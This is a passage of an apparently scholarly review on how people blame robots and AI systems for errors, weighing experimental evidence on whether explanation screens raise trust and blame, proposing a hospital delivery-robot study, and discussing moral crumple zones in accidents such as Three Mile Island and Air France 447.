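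Autonomy had a larger effect when people divided blame between a robot and a human working with it. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan had 164 people read about failures of human-robot teams and allocate blame among the human, the robot and the environment. A robot described as non-autonomous received almost as little blame as the environment, while an autonomous one received almost as much as the human. According to NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, participants "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous, but this overstates the result in the abstract.

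An autonomous robot also has more control over what happens. If a human is steering, the robot is a tool, and people can decide which agent caused the failure without considering the robot's mind. The experiment shows that people consider who was in control. It is much weaker evidence that attributing beliefs or goals to a robot raises blame when control stays the same, as it does across the hospital's three screens.

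An experiment by van der Woerdt and Haselager, which Stuart and Kneer describe, bears more directly on whether a robot could have prevented an error. People blamed a robot more, and attributed more agency to it, when it seemed to fail from lack of effort than from lack of ability. This suggests that the nurse would blame the robot more if the reason screen made her think it had not bothered to check the door, and less if she thought it had tried to help but could not tell a silent sensor from a locked door.

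### Names, hobbies and feelings

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) began with a correlational study in which 180 people read about moral violations by AI systems, all based on real incidents. In one, a photo service labelled pictures of a man's African American friends as gorillas. Participants divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. The AI received less than 8% on average, but its share was 3.8 percentage points higher for each additional point on a seven-point scale of how much mind people attributed to it. Nguyen and colleagues found a weak link between mock jurors' ratings of an AI's mind and the fault they assigned to it.

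Joo then ran two experiments. In one, 163 participants read about an AI that prioritized high-status people when deciding the order in which medical workers received vaccines. For some participants, the AI was called Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee, hiking and Star Wars, and had a dog. For the others, it had no name or biography. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds if they seem human* (2024) reports that, across all the studies, people blamed an AI considerably more when they saw its mind as more humanlike.

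Tay's biography doesn't explain why it put some workers ahead of others, or show that it could have foreseen the unfairness or had any duty to avoid it. If such details raise blame, they may do so by making the AI seem like a person to whom norms apply. In the Path Model, this requirement comes before intention. A hospital could produce this effect by giving its robot a name and a hobby, whatever explanation the screen shows.

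It is unclear whether attributed feelings matter to blame. When Joo considered agency and experience (the capacity to feel) together, experience predicted the AI's share of responsibility much more strongly than agency did. In Dawtry and Callan's second experiment, only agency predicted blame, but participants attributed almost no feeling to any of the machines, which left little variation to study. Giving Kneer and Stuart's most capable robot an analogue of emotions did not increase blame either. For the hospital, the answer matters for how much a screen showing the system's reasons could change blame, since beliefs and goals fall under agency.

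Attributed agency was even associated with less blame in a game where nobody could be sure who was at fault. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 people in Japan play ten rounds with a human, a robot and a computer in turn. In each round, both players chose whether to take more money or give it to the other. The researchers falsely told participants to expect about 500 yen, and all of them earned less. Afterwards, participants rated how far they and their partner had caused the shortfall and were responsible for it.

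People who attributed more agency to the robot after the game assigned it less responsibility relative to themselves (correlation −0.43), while those who attributed more feeling to it assigned it more (0.34). Neither correlation was significant for the computer. Kawai and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to believe an intelligent robot had caused the failure, so they looked for the cause in their own choices.

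This is compatible with the other results if agency affects different steps of the Path Model in different ways. When the robot clearly caused a failure, its apparent intelligence suggests that it could have done better, but when the cause is in doubt, that intelligence makes the robot seem less likely to have caused it. On the evening of the late antibiotic, the nurse may not know whether the robot or the pharmacy chose ward 6, so a screen that makes the robot seem intelligent might lead her to suspect the pharmacy.

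### Humanlike machines that attracted less blame

Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported in *The Mind in the Machine* that people trusted an autonomous car more, and blamed it less, when it was more humanlike. In their experiment, one hundred people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some had the same autonomous car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. The voice followed much the same script as the experimenter did in the plain autonomous car, so both groups heard similar information.

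Near the end, another vehicle pulled out and struck the participant's car. The researchers had designed the crash to be almost unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. Participants blamed Iris less than they blamed the plain autonomous car, by 0.44 standard deviations. They blamed both autonomous cars much more than the ordinary one, by 0.85 standard deviations for Iris and 1.29 for the plain version.

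Overall trust was 0.48 standard deviations higher with Iris, a difference that came largely from people's heart rates and startled reactions during the crash. Questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between the two autonomous cars. The blame score also included how responsible the designers and the company were and whether they deserved punishment, so some of the lower blame may have been leniency toward them.

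Waytz and colleagues expected this result because another driver caused the crash. They reasoned that people assume a competent driver hit by someone else did nothing wrong, and would assume the same of a car that seems to have a mind. They could not create the same crash with the participant's car at fault, so the experiment does not show what happens when a humanlike machine makes an error. It does refute the claim that attributing a mind always raises blame.

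A second experiment seems to support the same conclusion, but its evidence is much weaker. In Gall and Stanton's *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (2024), 31 people each played 24 short rounds of an air-traffic game with artificial teammates. Some teammates had a human face and a spoken greeting, while others looked like machines and were silent. Every teammate wore one, two or three stars to show a military rank below, equal to or above the participant's.

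On hard missions, people blamed the one-star humanlike teammate less than the one-star machine-like one, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant over all missions. People accepted more advice from humanlike teammates than from machine-like ones.

The stars, however, had no detectable effect on how participants saw their teammates' standing. Asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, participants gave all six average ratings between 3.75 and 3.95 out of 7. If participants ignored rank, the one-star teammates should not be considered on their own. With three stars, the difference on hard missions was reversed, and the humanlike teammate received about half a point more blame. Averaged over all three ranks, blame on hard missions was 3.7 for both kinds of teammate. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a human face and voice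 lower or raise blame.

Some participants did explain their blame in terms of rank, saying that they expected more from three-star agents, or that the one-star agent was the least experienced and still needed to develop its skills. These comments resemble Hamilton's finding about people in higher positions and suggest that expectations of a machine may affect blame more than how human it looks.

Expectations can also soften people's reactions to errors, apart from any effect on blame. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) found that people responded more favourably to a system's failure if the researchers had described the system as "AI" rather than "algorithmic". People assumed that a rule-based system would repeat its error, while a self-learning one might improve. The study measured trust and satisfaction, not blame, but it suggests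 why a nurse might react worse to the hospital's mechanistic screen, since its rule about silent sensors will keep producing the same error.

### Whether the blame comes first

Many of these findings depend on people who rated a machine's mind and its blameworthiness in the same sitting, so a correlation between the ratings does not show which led to the other. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *The Nature of Blame*, contrast "blame-late" models, in which people infer mental states and then blame, with "blame-early" models, in which the blame comes first. A nurse who is furious about the antibiotic might want something to hold responsible. She might then say on a questionnaire that the robot can plan, because blaming it would not make sense otherwise.

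Psychologists disagree about how common this is between people. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, describe "blame validation", in which people revise the evidence to support an initial decision to blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests in a reply to Malle and colleagues that judgments of blame may run in both directions and go through several rounds. Malle and colleagues accept that motives and emotions affect blame but think social pressure limits the distortion. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities expect people to support their blame with appropriate evidence because wrongful blame is harmful.

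The pressure to justify blame may be weaker when the target is a machine. Joo points out that an AI is a convenient target because blame does not harm it as it would a person. A delivery robot will not object that the nurse has misjudged it, and her colleagues have little reason to defend it. If the need to justify blame keeps people from inventing mental states to support it, they may invent them more freely for robots than for one another.

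Dawtry and Callan did not test a model in which blame leads people to attribute agency. They consider that direction unlikely, because they see no reason for people to blame a "robot" more than a "machine" for an identical accident unless they first think the robot has some quality that deserves it. Because they assigned the labels at random, their results show that the label affected ratings of both agency and blame, but not that one led to the other. In their military experiment, people rated the robot's agency before they read about the shooting, so blame for the shooting could not have influenced those ratings. The robot's abilities could still have raised blame in some other way, for instance by making its mistake more surprising.

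Kawai and colleagues had participants rate their partners' minds before and after the game. The earlier ratings did not correlate significantly with how participants assigned cause or responsibility, but some of the later ones did. If participants had assigned blame based on the mind they first saw in the robot, the earlier ratings should have predicted blame too. The lack of a correlation is weak evidence with 48 participants, but it suggests that the way the game went, or the blame itself, changed how people saw the robot.

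An error can also change how much of a mind people attribute to a machine for reasons other than blame. Dawtry and Callan cite evidence that people attribute more agency to robots that behave unpredictably, presumably to make sense of them. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Swiderska and Küster in which people attributed less of a mind to robots that acted maliciously than to robots that acted kindly. Ratings of a machine's mind collected after an accident therefore reflect both what people thought of the machine beforehand and their reaction to the accident.

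The direction of causation is clearest where the researchers controlled what the robot knew. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, they decided whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, so participants' blame cannot have produced the difference in knowledge. A nurse who reads "I believed the door was locked" on a hospital screen has to judge for herself whether the robot could have known better. She will usually already know that the drugs are late, so blame could influence her judgment.

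## Experiments on transparency and blame

Few experiments have varied how much a system explains itself and then measured how much people blame it for an error. In the main ones, explanations left blame of the system roughly unchanged or lowered it slightly, whereas the trust-and-blame argument implies that they should raise it. This is only limited evidence against the argument's conclusion, because most of the explanations did not mention beliefs or goals and most of the samples were too small to detect a modest effect.

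### A robot that explained its behaviour

Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, drew on an observational study of a hospital delivery robot. They then ran an experiment with four conditions that varied how much autonomy a robot had and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, and gave less of both to themselves and other participants. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan later found a similar effect of autonomy.

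According to the abstract, people blamed other participants less when the robot explained itself, but they did not blame the robot less. The abstract doesn't report that they blamed it more, either. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.

An explanation may clear people who would otherwise be suspected. Hsiung, León and colleagues (2023), in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event*, mention a field observation in which nurses blamed co-workers for disturbing a delivery robot when it behaved inexplicably. In the constructed case, the nurse on ward 4 might suspect that the pharmacist had entered the wrong ward, and either explanatory screen would show that the pharmacist had not.

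Later papers describe Kim and Hinds's 2006 result in ways that don't match the abstract. Wortham and colleagues write that transparency goes with less credit or blame for the robot and more for humans, which is close to the reverse of what the abstract reports. Their description fits what Kim and Hinds found for a less autonomous robot, so they may have mixed up the two halves of the experiment. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, whose own experiments appear below, write that explanations reduced blame of the machine's users. That is closer, although the abstract refers to "other participants" rather than users.

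Hsiung and colleagues extended the experiment to pairs of people instead of a person and a robot. Fifty-five participants carried a weighted box along a fixed path with a partner, and some pairs met a surprising event on the way. Participants who met the event trusted their partners more afterwards than those who did not. They spread the blame for a poor result among themselves, their partners and the event, with no clear difference between the three, while the others tended to blame themselves. The experiment involved no display, but its results suggest that a single change to a task can affect both trust and how people divide blame.

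### Poisonous mushrooms

The most detailed evidence comes from two online experiments by Mara, Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), reported in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*. Participants imagined gathering mushrooms for a meal. They decided from photographs which mushrooms to pick, with help from an app called Forestly that classified each one as edible or poisonous.

In the first experiment, 410 people judged 15 photographs. The app showed 208 participants only its classification. The other 202 also saw two visual explanations, a heat map highlighting the parts of the photograph that had mattered most to the classification and a set of example images from the app's training data.

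All participants then read a short story in which they picked a mushroom on the app's recommendation and gave it to a friend. The mushroom was poisonous, and the friend suffered nausea, vomiting and diarrhoea. They rated how much they blamed the AI and how much they blamed themselves, from 1 ("no blame at all") to 7 ("the greatest possible amount of blame").

The second experiment had 501 participants in four groups of about 125. It turned the task into a game with 10 mushrooms and tested three explanations separately: the heat map, the example images, and highlighted parts of the photograph labelled with the concepts the classifier had detected there.

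| Display | Blame of the AI (1 to 7) | Blame of oneself (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: classification only | 4.15 | 5.34 |
| First experiment: heat map and examples | 3.72 | 5.53 |
| Second experiment: classification only | 4.72 | 4.61 |
| Second experiment: heat map | 4.53 | 4.71 |
| Second experiment: examples | 4.62 | 4.95 |
| Second experiment: labelled regions | 4.60 | 4.74 |

In the first experiment, people who saw explanations blamed the AI less, by 0.25 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44). Self-blame did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, people who saw explanations again blamed the AI slightly less, by 0.06 to 0.12 standard deviations depending on the kind of explanation, but none of these differences was close to significant. Mara and colleagues conclude that they could not replicate their first result.

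The story may have affected blame more than the display did. People who saw only classifications blamed the AI 0.57 points more in the second experiment than in the first, a larger difference than any explanation produced. The second story was worded slightly differently and described the friend as a mushroom enthusiast, but the participants and the task had also changed, so it is unclear which difference was responsible.

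A more serious limitation is that no participant saw an explanation of the fatal error. Participants saw explanations for the mushrooms in the task, then imagined a different mushroom that the app had got wrong. They had to guess what the heat map for that mushroom would have looked like, or ignore it. By contrast, a nurse who finds that the robot has delivered drugs to the wrong ward can read the explanation for that delivery.

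### What the second experiment could have detected

Failing to replicate a small effect is weak evidence that it does not exist. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it if the effect is real.

| Effect size *d* | People needed in each group |
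|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.15 | 698 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. With about 125 people per group, the second mushroom experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. The researchers also used a stricter cutoff because they were comparing three explanation groups with one control group. That cutoff reduced the chance for any one comparison to a little over a third.

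The results of the two experiments are compatible. In the second experiment, explanations lowered blame by about 0.09 standard deviations across the three explanation groups combined, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.29 to an increase of 0.12. That interval includes the first experiment's reduction of 0.25. Averaging the two results, weighted by precision, gives a reduction of about 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31). This average is only a rough guide because the experiments used different explanations and stories, and because a first result that only just reaches significance often turns out to be too large.

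The upper end of these ranges matters most for the trust-and-blame hypothesis. The second experiment's range includes a small increase in blame, about as large as the 0.15 in the invented example of a reason screen, but the first experiment's does not. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that heat maps and example images raise blame of an AI enough to matter, at least with this task and this story.

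These experiments provide much less evidence about reason explanations. A heat map is mechanistic because it marks the parts of a picture that influenced a calculation. Example images show what the classifier treats as similar. Neither describes the app as having beliefs, goals or intentions, so the experiments don't directly test whether showing a system's reasoning leads people to attribute intentionality to it.

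### Intention, responsibility and blame

The second mushroom experiment is relevant to the argument's third premise. After rating blame, participants rated whether the AI acted with intention, had a mind of its own, had free will, could make its own decisions and was responsible for its actions. Blame of the AI had almost no correlation with the first four ratings (0.09, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) but did correlate with responsibility (0.30).

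The correlation between attributed mind and blame was close to zero. Mara and colleagues describe the two as indirectly associated, because people who attributed more of a mind to the AI also considered it more responsible (the correlation was 0.43 for intention), and responsibility correlated with blame at 0.30. But those two correlations do not guarantee that attributed mind and blame are related. The 0.30 is also unsurprising, because calling something responsible for its actions is so close to blaming it.

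The near-zero correlations are evidence against the premise that attributed intentionality raises blame, but weaker evidence than they appear. Participants mostly rejected the idea that the app had intentions, with an average rating of 1.79 out of 5, so there was little variation in the ratings to correlate with blame. An app that labels photographs shows few signs of agency compared with a robot that changes its route.

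Participants' written comments fit the Path Model's steps for unintended harm. Most did not think anyone had meant to poison the friend. They blamed themselves for not asking an expert, the AI for not considering enough features of the mushroom, and the developers for not checking the app. Some based blame on causation alone and said that everyone who had contributed was partly to blame.

The researchers also asked people in all four groups these questions, so their data could show whether any of the explanations changed how much of a mind people thought the app had. The paper doesn't report that comparison and calls for future studies of the question, but the data are public, so anyone could make a first attempt at answering it now.

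### A rejected applicant and an untreated patient

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) used verbal explanations, which are closer to what a hospital robot might display. In the first experiment, 209 people read about a company whose AI system rejected a job applicant named Taylor. The system either gave no explanation, explained that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or explained that it had rejected Taylor because she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved.

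The second experiment was set in a hospital. Taylor arrived in the emergency room with symptoms of a heart attack, and the AI classified her as non-critical. Again, the AI gave either no explanation, an ordinary one (she had no pre-existing conditions) or a discriminatory one. After eight hours, she either died or saw a doctor and got medication. The third experiment varied the patient and the illness, and included explanations based on race, which doctors may lawfully consider in some decisions about kidney disease.

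| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the explanation on blame of the AI | Effect on blame of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | 209 | None detected | Higher if discriminatory |
| Emergency room | 406 | Slightly lower if ordinary than if discriminatory | Higher if discriminatory |
| Emergency room, varied cases | 538 | None detected | Higher if discriminatory |

Across the three experiments, people blamed the AI, its developer and its user (the company or hospital) about as much when the system gave an ordinary explanation as when it gave none. A discriminatory explanation raised blame of the developer most, raised blame of the user less, and had almost no effect on blame of the AI. In the first experiment, the kind of explanation accounted for 17% of the variation in blame of the developer and about 1% of the variation in blame of the AI.

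The null result for ordinary explanations is stronger than the one in the second mushroom experiment because Lima and colleagues combined all three samples. They had planned the first two experiments to detect a difference of 0.5, with 67 people per group, so each could easily have missed a smaller one. If the groups were about equal in size, the combined comparison of ordinary explanations with no explanation included about 385 people on each side. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2, though it could still have missed one of 0.1.

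The discriminatory explanation is an odd test of transparency because it changed what people learned about the decision as well as how much they learned. Rejecting Taylor for her gender is worse than rejecting her for inexperience. People who read the discriminatory explanation blamed the developer more because it exposed a fault, which is what advocates of transparency want explanations to do. The result supports a weak version of the claim that showing a system's reasoning can raise blame. The extra blame went to people and organisations, and it did not depend on making the system look like an agent.

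It is unclear whether these explanations count as reason explanations. "Because Taylor lacked the necessary experience" could be a premise in the system's reasoning or the input that triggered a rule, and the wording attributes no belief or desire to the system. The experiments did not measure trust, so they cannot show whether trust and blame rise together.

People's general views on blaming machines seemed to matter much more than the explanation. The researchers sorted participants' written justifications into categories. People who wrote that the machine had made the decision or was to blame gave the AI about 1.8 points more blame on a seven-point scale, other things being equal, while people who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. Including these categories in the statistical model raised the share of variation in blame of the AI that it accounted for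 from 3% to 44%.

Some of that 44% is close to circular, since someone who has just given the AI a high score is likely to write that the AI is to blame. The 3% doesn't have this problem, and it covers the explanation and the harm to the patient combined. If a hospital's nurses already disagree about whether a robot can be blamed at all, the wording on its screen is unlikely to make them agree.

### Justifications and repairs

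The mushroom and Taylor experiments concern harms that looked like mistakes or bad rules. A robot can also break a norm on purpose because another norm seems more important, and in such cases its stated reasons do seem to affect blame. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, ran three experiments with 3,596 people in total. They distinguished an explanation of why a robot acted from a justification, which also states the norms and values the action upheld.

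Suppose the hospital robot deliberately skipped ward 4. It could explain its choice ("I went to ward 6 first because its patient was due a dose") or justify it ("I went to ward 6 first because the sickest patient should come first"). Phillips and Malle found that justifications softened moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with its action.

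They conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation but still appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. Of all these results, this comes closest to showing that people can trust and blame a robot at the same time. But the justification reduced disapproval as it restored trust. A reason explanation that cites a good enough reason therefore seems to lower blame, whereas the hypothesis predicts that blame will rise.

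This may not apply to ordinary errors. The robot that misread a silent sensor was not resolving a conflict between norms, and "I wanted to avoid a delay" is a poor justification for delivering drugs to the wrong patients.

*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* suggests that the reason a robot gives for its behaviour often matters little. The researchers first identified five ways of explaining a robot's behaviour: advancing itself, advancing others, doing what is good, doing what is logical and doing what is normal. They then had a robot use these to explain morally ambiguous behaviour. When people saw the robot on video, the choice of explanation had no significant effect on their moral judgments or trust. When the robot was in the same room, people held it less responsible for behaviour involving liberty or oppression if it appealed to what was normal, but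 their trust still did not change.

A larger body of research concerns how robots can recover trust after failing. Recent reviews differ on how well explanations work. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) ranks them with apologies and promises as the most effective strategies, and cites work in which detailed explanations restored more trust than generic ones and made the robot seem more intelligent. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results, including a study in which no strategy fully restored trust after repeated violations. These studies mostly measure trust alone. Trust could recover because people blame the robot less, or because they still blame it but expect it to do better.

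Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, showed 512 people a consultation in which an AI doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil. The AI then attributed the error either to inaccurate information it had retrieved or to insufficient information from the user. Trust recovered more when the AI took responsibility and when it looked human. The experiment did not measure blame, but the paper cites earlier research in which accepting responsibility tended to attract blame from the person harmed.

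A system that admits a fault, as when the robot tells the nurse "I should have checked the door," might gain trust and attract blame at the same time. Both would then rise, as the trust-and-blame argument concludes, but because of the admission rather than the impression that the robot has beliefs. An engineer could perhaps get much the same result by writing the admission in mechanistic terms ("Fault in this unit's route table").

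### Other routes from transparency to blame

These results are easier to interpret if transparency affects blame in several ways at once. At least three processes could contribute to *c*, the part of the effect not mediated by attributed intentionality. Some would raise blame and others would lower it.

A robot that explains its decisions seems more capable, so people may expect more of it and think it should have known better. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, an abstract on road accidents, gives this some support. In five of six scenarios, people blamed an autonomous vehicle more than a human driver for the same accident and trusted it less. The sixth scenario reversed the pattern, and a follow-up traced this to how foreseeable the accident was for the human. Blame depended on what people thought each kind of driver could do, and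 here too, higher blame went with lower trust.

Lima and colleagues found no sign that explanations raised people's expectations about an AI's duties. In their first two experiments, participants rated how responsible the AI was for making sure the decision was correct, and the explanation did not reliably change those ratings. Each system gave only a one-sentence explanation, which may not be enough to make a machine look impressive.

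An explanation can also excuse a system, as it might if it showed that a door sensor had sent no signal. Without an explanation, the nurse may imagine something worse. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch study "phantom costs", the bad intentions and risks that people imagine when a person or robot makes an overly generous offer without sufficient explanation. A screen that shows only the system's status may therefore be a poor baseline for measuring attributed intentions, since some people will imagine intentions when no explanation is given.

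Finally, an explanation may give the user a chance to spot the error. If the heat map highlights a patch of grass instead of the mushroom, a careful user should become suspicious, and someone who eats the mushroom anyway has less reason to blame the app. Mara and colleagues interpreted their first experiment this way, suggesting that people find it easier to make the AI a scapegoat when they get no explanation.

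Their evidence that blame moves from the AI to the user is thin. If it did, people who blamed the AI less should have blamed themselves more, but in the second experiment the correlation between the two was 0.01. People who thought they could have recognised the error did blame themselves slightly more (a correlation of 0.17). Those who saw example images blamed themselves 0.25 standard deviations more than those who saw only classifications, which is suggestive, but the difference was not significant after correction for the three comparisons.

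| Route | Blame of the system | Blame of the user | A measurement that would help identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed intentionality | Higher | No clear change | Ratings of beliefs and goals |
| Raised expectations | Higher | No clear change | Ratings of what the system should and could have done |
| Excusing information | Lower | No clear change | Ratings of how far the cause was outside its control |
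| Chance to spot the error | Lower | Higher | Whether users think they could have noticed |

The routes can cancel out, so each may still affect blame even when an experiment finds no overall change. For example, a heat map might excuse the app a little but also make it look a little more capable. The balance between these effects could also vary between displays. Mara and colleagues point out that their explanations justified a single recommendation, and that people might react differently if they could ask why the app had rejected the alternatives. Being able to ask would give users more control and might make them more blameworthy, whereas a system that only justifies its recommendation might irritate people and lead them to blame it more.

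### The missing experiment

A direct test of the argument would compare three displays, with and without an error, and measure trust, attributed mind and blame in the same people. For the hospital robot, the displays might read as follows:

| Display | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| No explanation | "Delivery complete: ward 6." |
| Mechanistic explanation | "Ward 4 door sensor sent no signal; door status defaulted to locked; route program selected ward 6 as shortest delay." |
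| Reason explanation | "Robot got no signal from ward 4 door sensor, believed the door was locked, and chose ward 6 because it wanted the shortest delay." |

Both explanations give the same facts in the same order, and neither uses "I", so any difference in their effects would come from the words about believing, choosing and wanting. In the version without an error, ward 4's door really is locked and ward 6 is its agreed substitute, so the robot can show the same three messages after a correct delivery.

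The groups without an error would provide a comparison for trust, and their ratings of the robot's beliefs and goals could not be a by-product of blame, because nothing would have gone wrong. In the groups with an error, researchers could ask about trust before and after the misdelivery, and vary whether participants first rated the robot's mind or how much they blamed it. They should ask separately whether the robot caused the delay, and how much participants blame the nurse, the pharmacist and the manufacturer.

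If the argument is right, the reason explanation will raise trust, attributed intentionality and blame compared with no explanation. If both explanations raised blame equally, the mental terms would not be the cause, and raised expectations would be a more likely one. If the reason explanation raised attributed intentionality but not blame, either the third premise would be false for this error or the explanation would also be lowering blame in some other way. The separate ratings of duty, control and cause would help distinguish these possibilities.

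The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. A study with six groups of 251 people, or 1,506 in all, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 between any two displays. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 9,400 people in all. Showing that the effect is negligible (smaller than 0.1 in either direction) would take roughly 1,700 people per group, even if the true effect were zero. An online experiment with a written story could recruit that many people, but an experiment in a hospital could not. Several stories would be better than one, because blame varied so much between the two mushroom experiments.

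A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does all this, though some studies partly do. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) varied transparency and outcome in a virtual military mission with 82 people and a robot that pursued its goal in an unexpected way, but they measured how trustworthy the robot seemed, not blame. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared explanations with silence, apology, denial and compensation after two kinds of violation, and also measured trust. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, asked 400 people about a robot's mind to see whether their answers affected how well it could repair their trust.

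Of the studies on blame, the framing study came closest, because it gave different reasons for the same robot behaviour and measured both trust and responsibility. But all five frames described what the robot was trying to do, so the study did not compare them with a mechanistic explanation.

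## Who is blamed, and whether blaming the system is a mistake

If the reason screen does lead the nurse to blame the robot for the late antibiotic, the harm depends on whether she blames people less as a result. She might be angry with the robot and still hold the hospital's engineers fully responsible for the rule about silent sensors. Or she might decide that the robot made the mistake and give no further thought to the engineers, who could repair the rule, and another trolley may then go astray.

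Some ways of measuring blame cannot separate these outcomes. In the mushroom and job-applicant experiments, people rated each party on its own scale, so blame of the AI could rise without any other rating falling. In Joo's first study, people divided a fixed total among the parties, so the AI's share could rise only if someone else's fell. A rising share for the AI in a study like Joo's therefore doesn't show that people have become more lenient towards the humans.

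Blame can also settle on the wrong human. The hospital might fault the nurse for not reading the screen.

### The nearest operator

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who protects the reputation of an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

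One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

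Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it brought the reading back into range and set the warning off again. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

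Elish acknowledges that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, but she argues that they took more of the blame than their control over events warranted. A study by Awad and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, gives some experimental support for this pattern. When a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation while displaying an error message that implied it had not. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests several reasons for the difference. The accidents became public slowly, after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The software had not worked as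 designed. And the technicians could tell that something was wrong only from patients who reported pain.

The most relevant detail for transparency is that a false display misled the technicians, who escaped blame, while the Air France pilots had enough information to recover and were blamed. When operators have information, it looks as though they could have prevented the harm, so the hospital's mechanistic screen might expose the nurse to more blame. Elish chose the three accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot establish that information increases blame. In the mushroom experiments, explanations had little clear effect on how much people blamed themselves, but those participants were judging their own conduct, and a manager reviewing the nurse's evening may be less forgiving.

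### The appearance of control

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that explanations can shift responsibility away from developers and towards the system and the people whose cases it decides. Their argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment of its own.

The paper's account of the system closely matches the second and third premises of the trust-and-blame argument. It starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blame responds to the reasons on which someone acted. A system that explains its decisions afterwards appears to have such reasons, so people may regard it as a proper target of blame. It may also look more capable, which could raise blame even if people see no intention in what it did. Three of the same researchers ran the later Taylor experiments, in which ordinary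 explanations did not measurably raise blame of the AI, so their data do not support this part of the argument.

The claim about people subject to decisions has been tested less. It relies on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires, among other things, that someone understand what a system can do and what effects it has. Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, with the explanation that it would have been approved if she had $5,000 more in savings. She now seems to understand the system and to know how to get a different result, so if it rejects her again, the failure may seem to be her fault. Yet she did not choose the criteria, cannot inspect the data, and may have no way of getting $5,000. Lima and colleagues consider this kind of control illusory. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who objects that a heat map shows which parts of an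 image a model used but not how it used them.

Explanations sometimes give people real power to challenge a decision. An applicant who learns that a system rejected her because she is a woman has grounds for a complaint, and people who read such an explanation in the Taylor experiments blamed the developer more. Lima and colleagues would answer that the explanation can also burden her. Under US employment law, the victim has to prove this kind of discrimination, and an explanation that seems to help her do so makes it easier to leave that task to her.

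The nurse differs from the loan applicant because she uses the robot, which makes no decision about her. The paper discusses users less, noting only that their closeness to a harmful decision may lead them to absorb responsibility from designers, much like Elish's operators. It leaves the question to later work.

Developers could also exploit the effect, since they choose what an explanation emphasises. They could hide their own role by emphasising what the system decided, or make the result look like the applicant's choice by emphasising what she could have done. The paper therefore recommends models that people can follow from the start over explanations added afterwards, and advises against wording that stresses the system's role as an agent. That advice would allow the hospital's mechanistic screen but not the statement "I believed the door was locked".

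### Jurors who could no longer blame the machine

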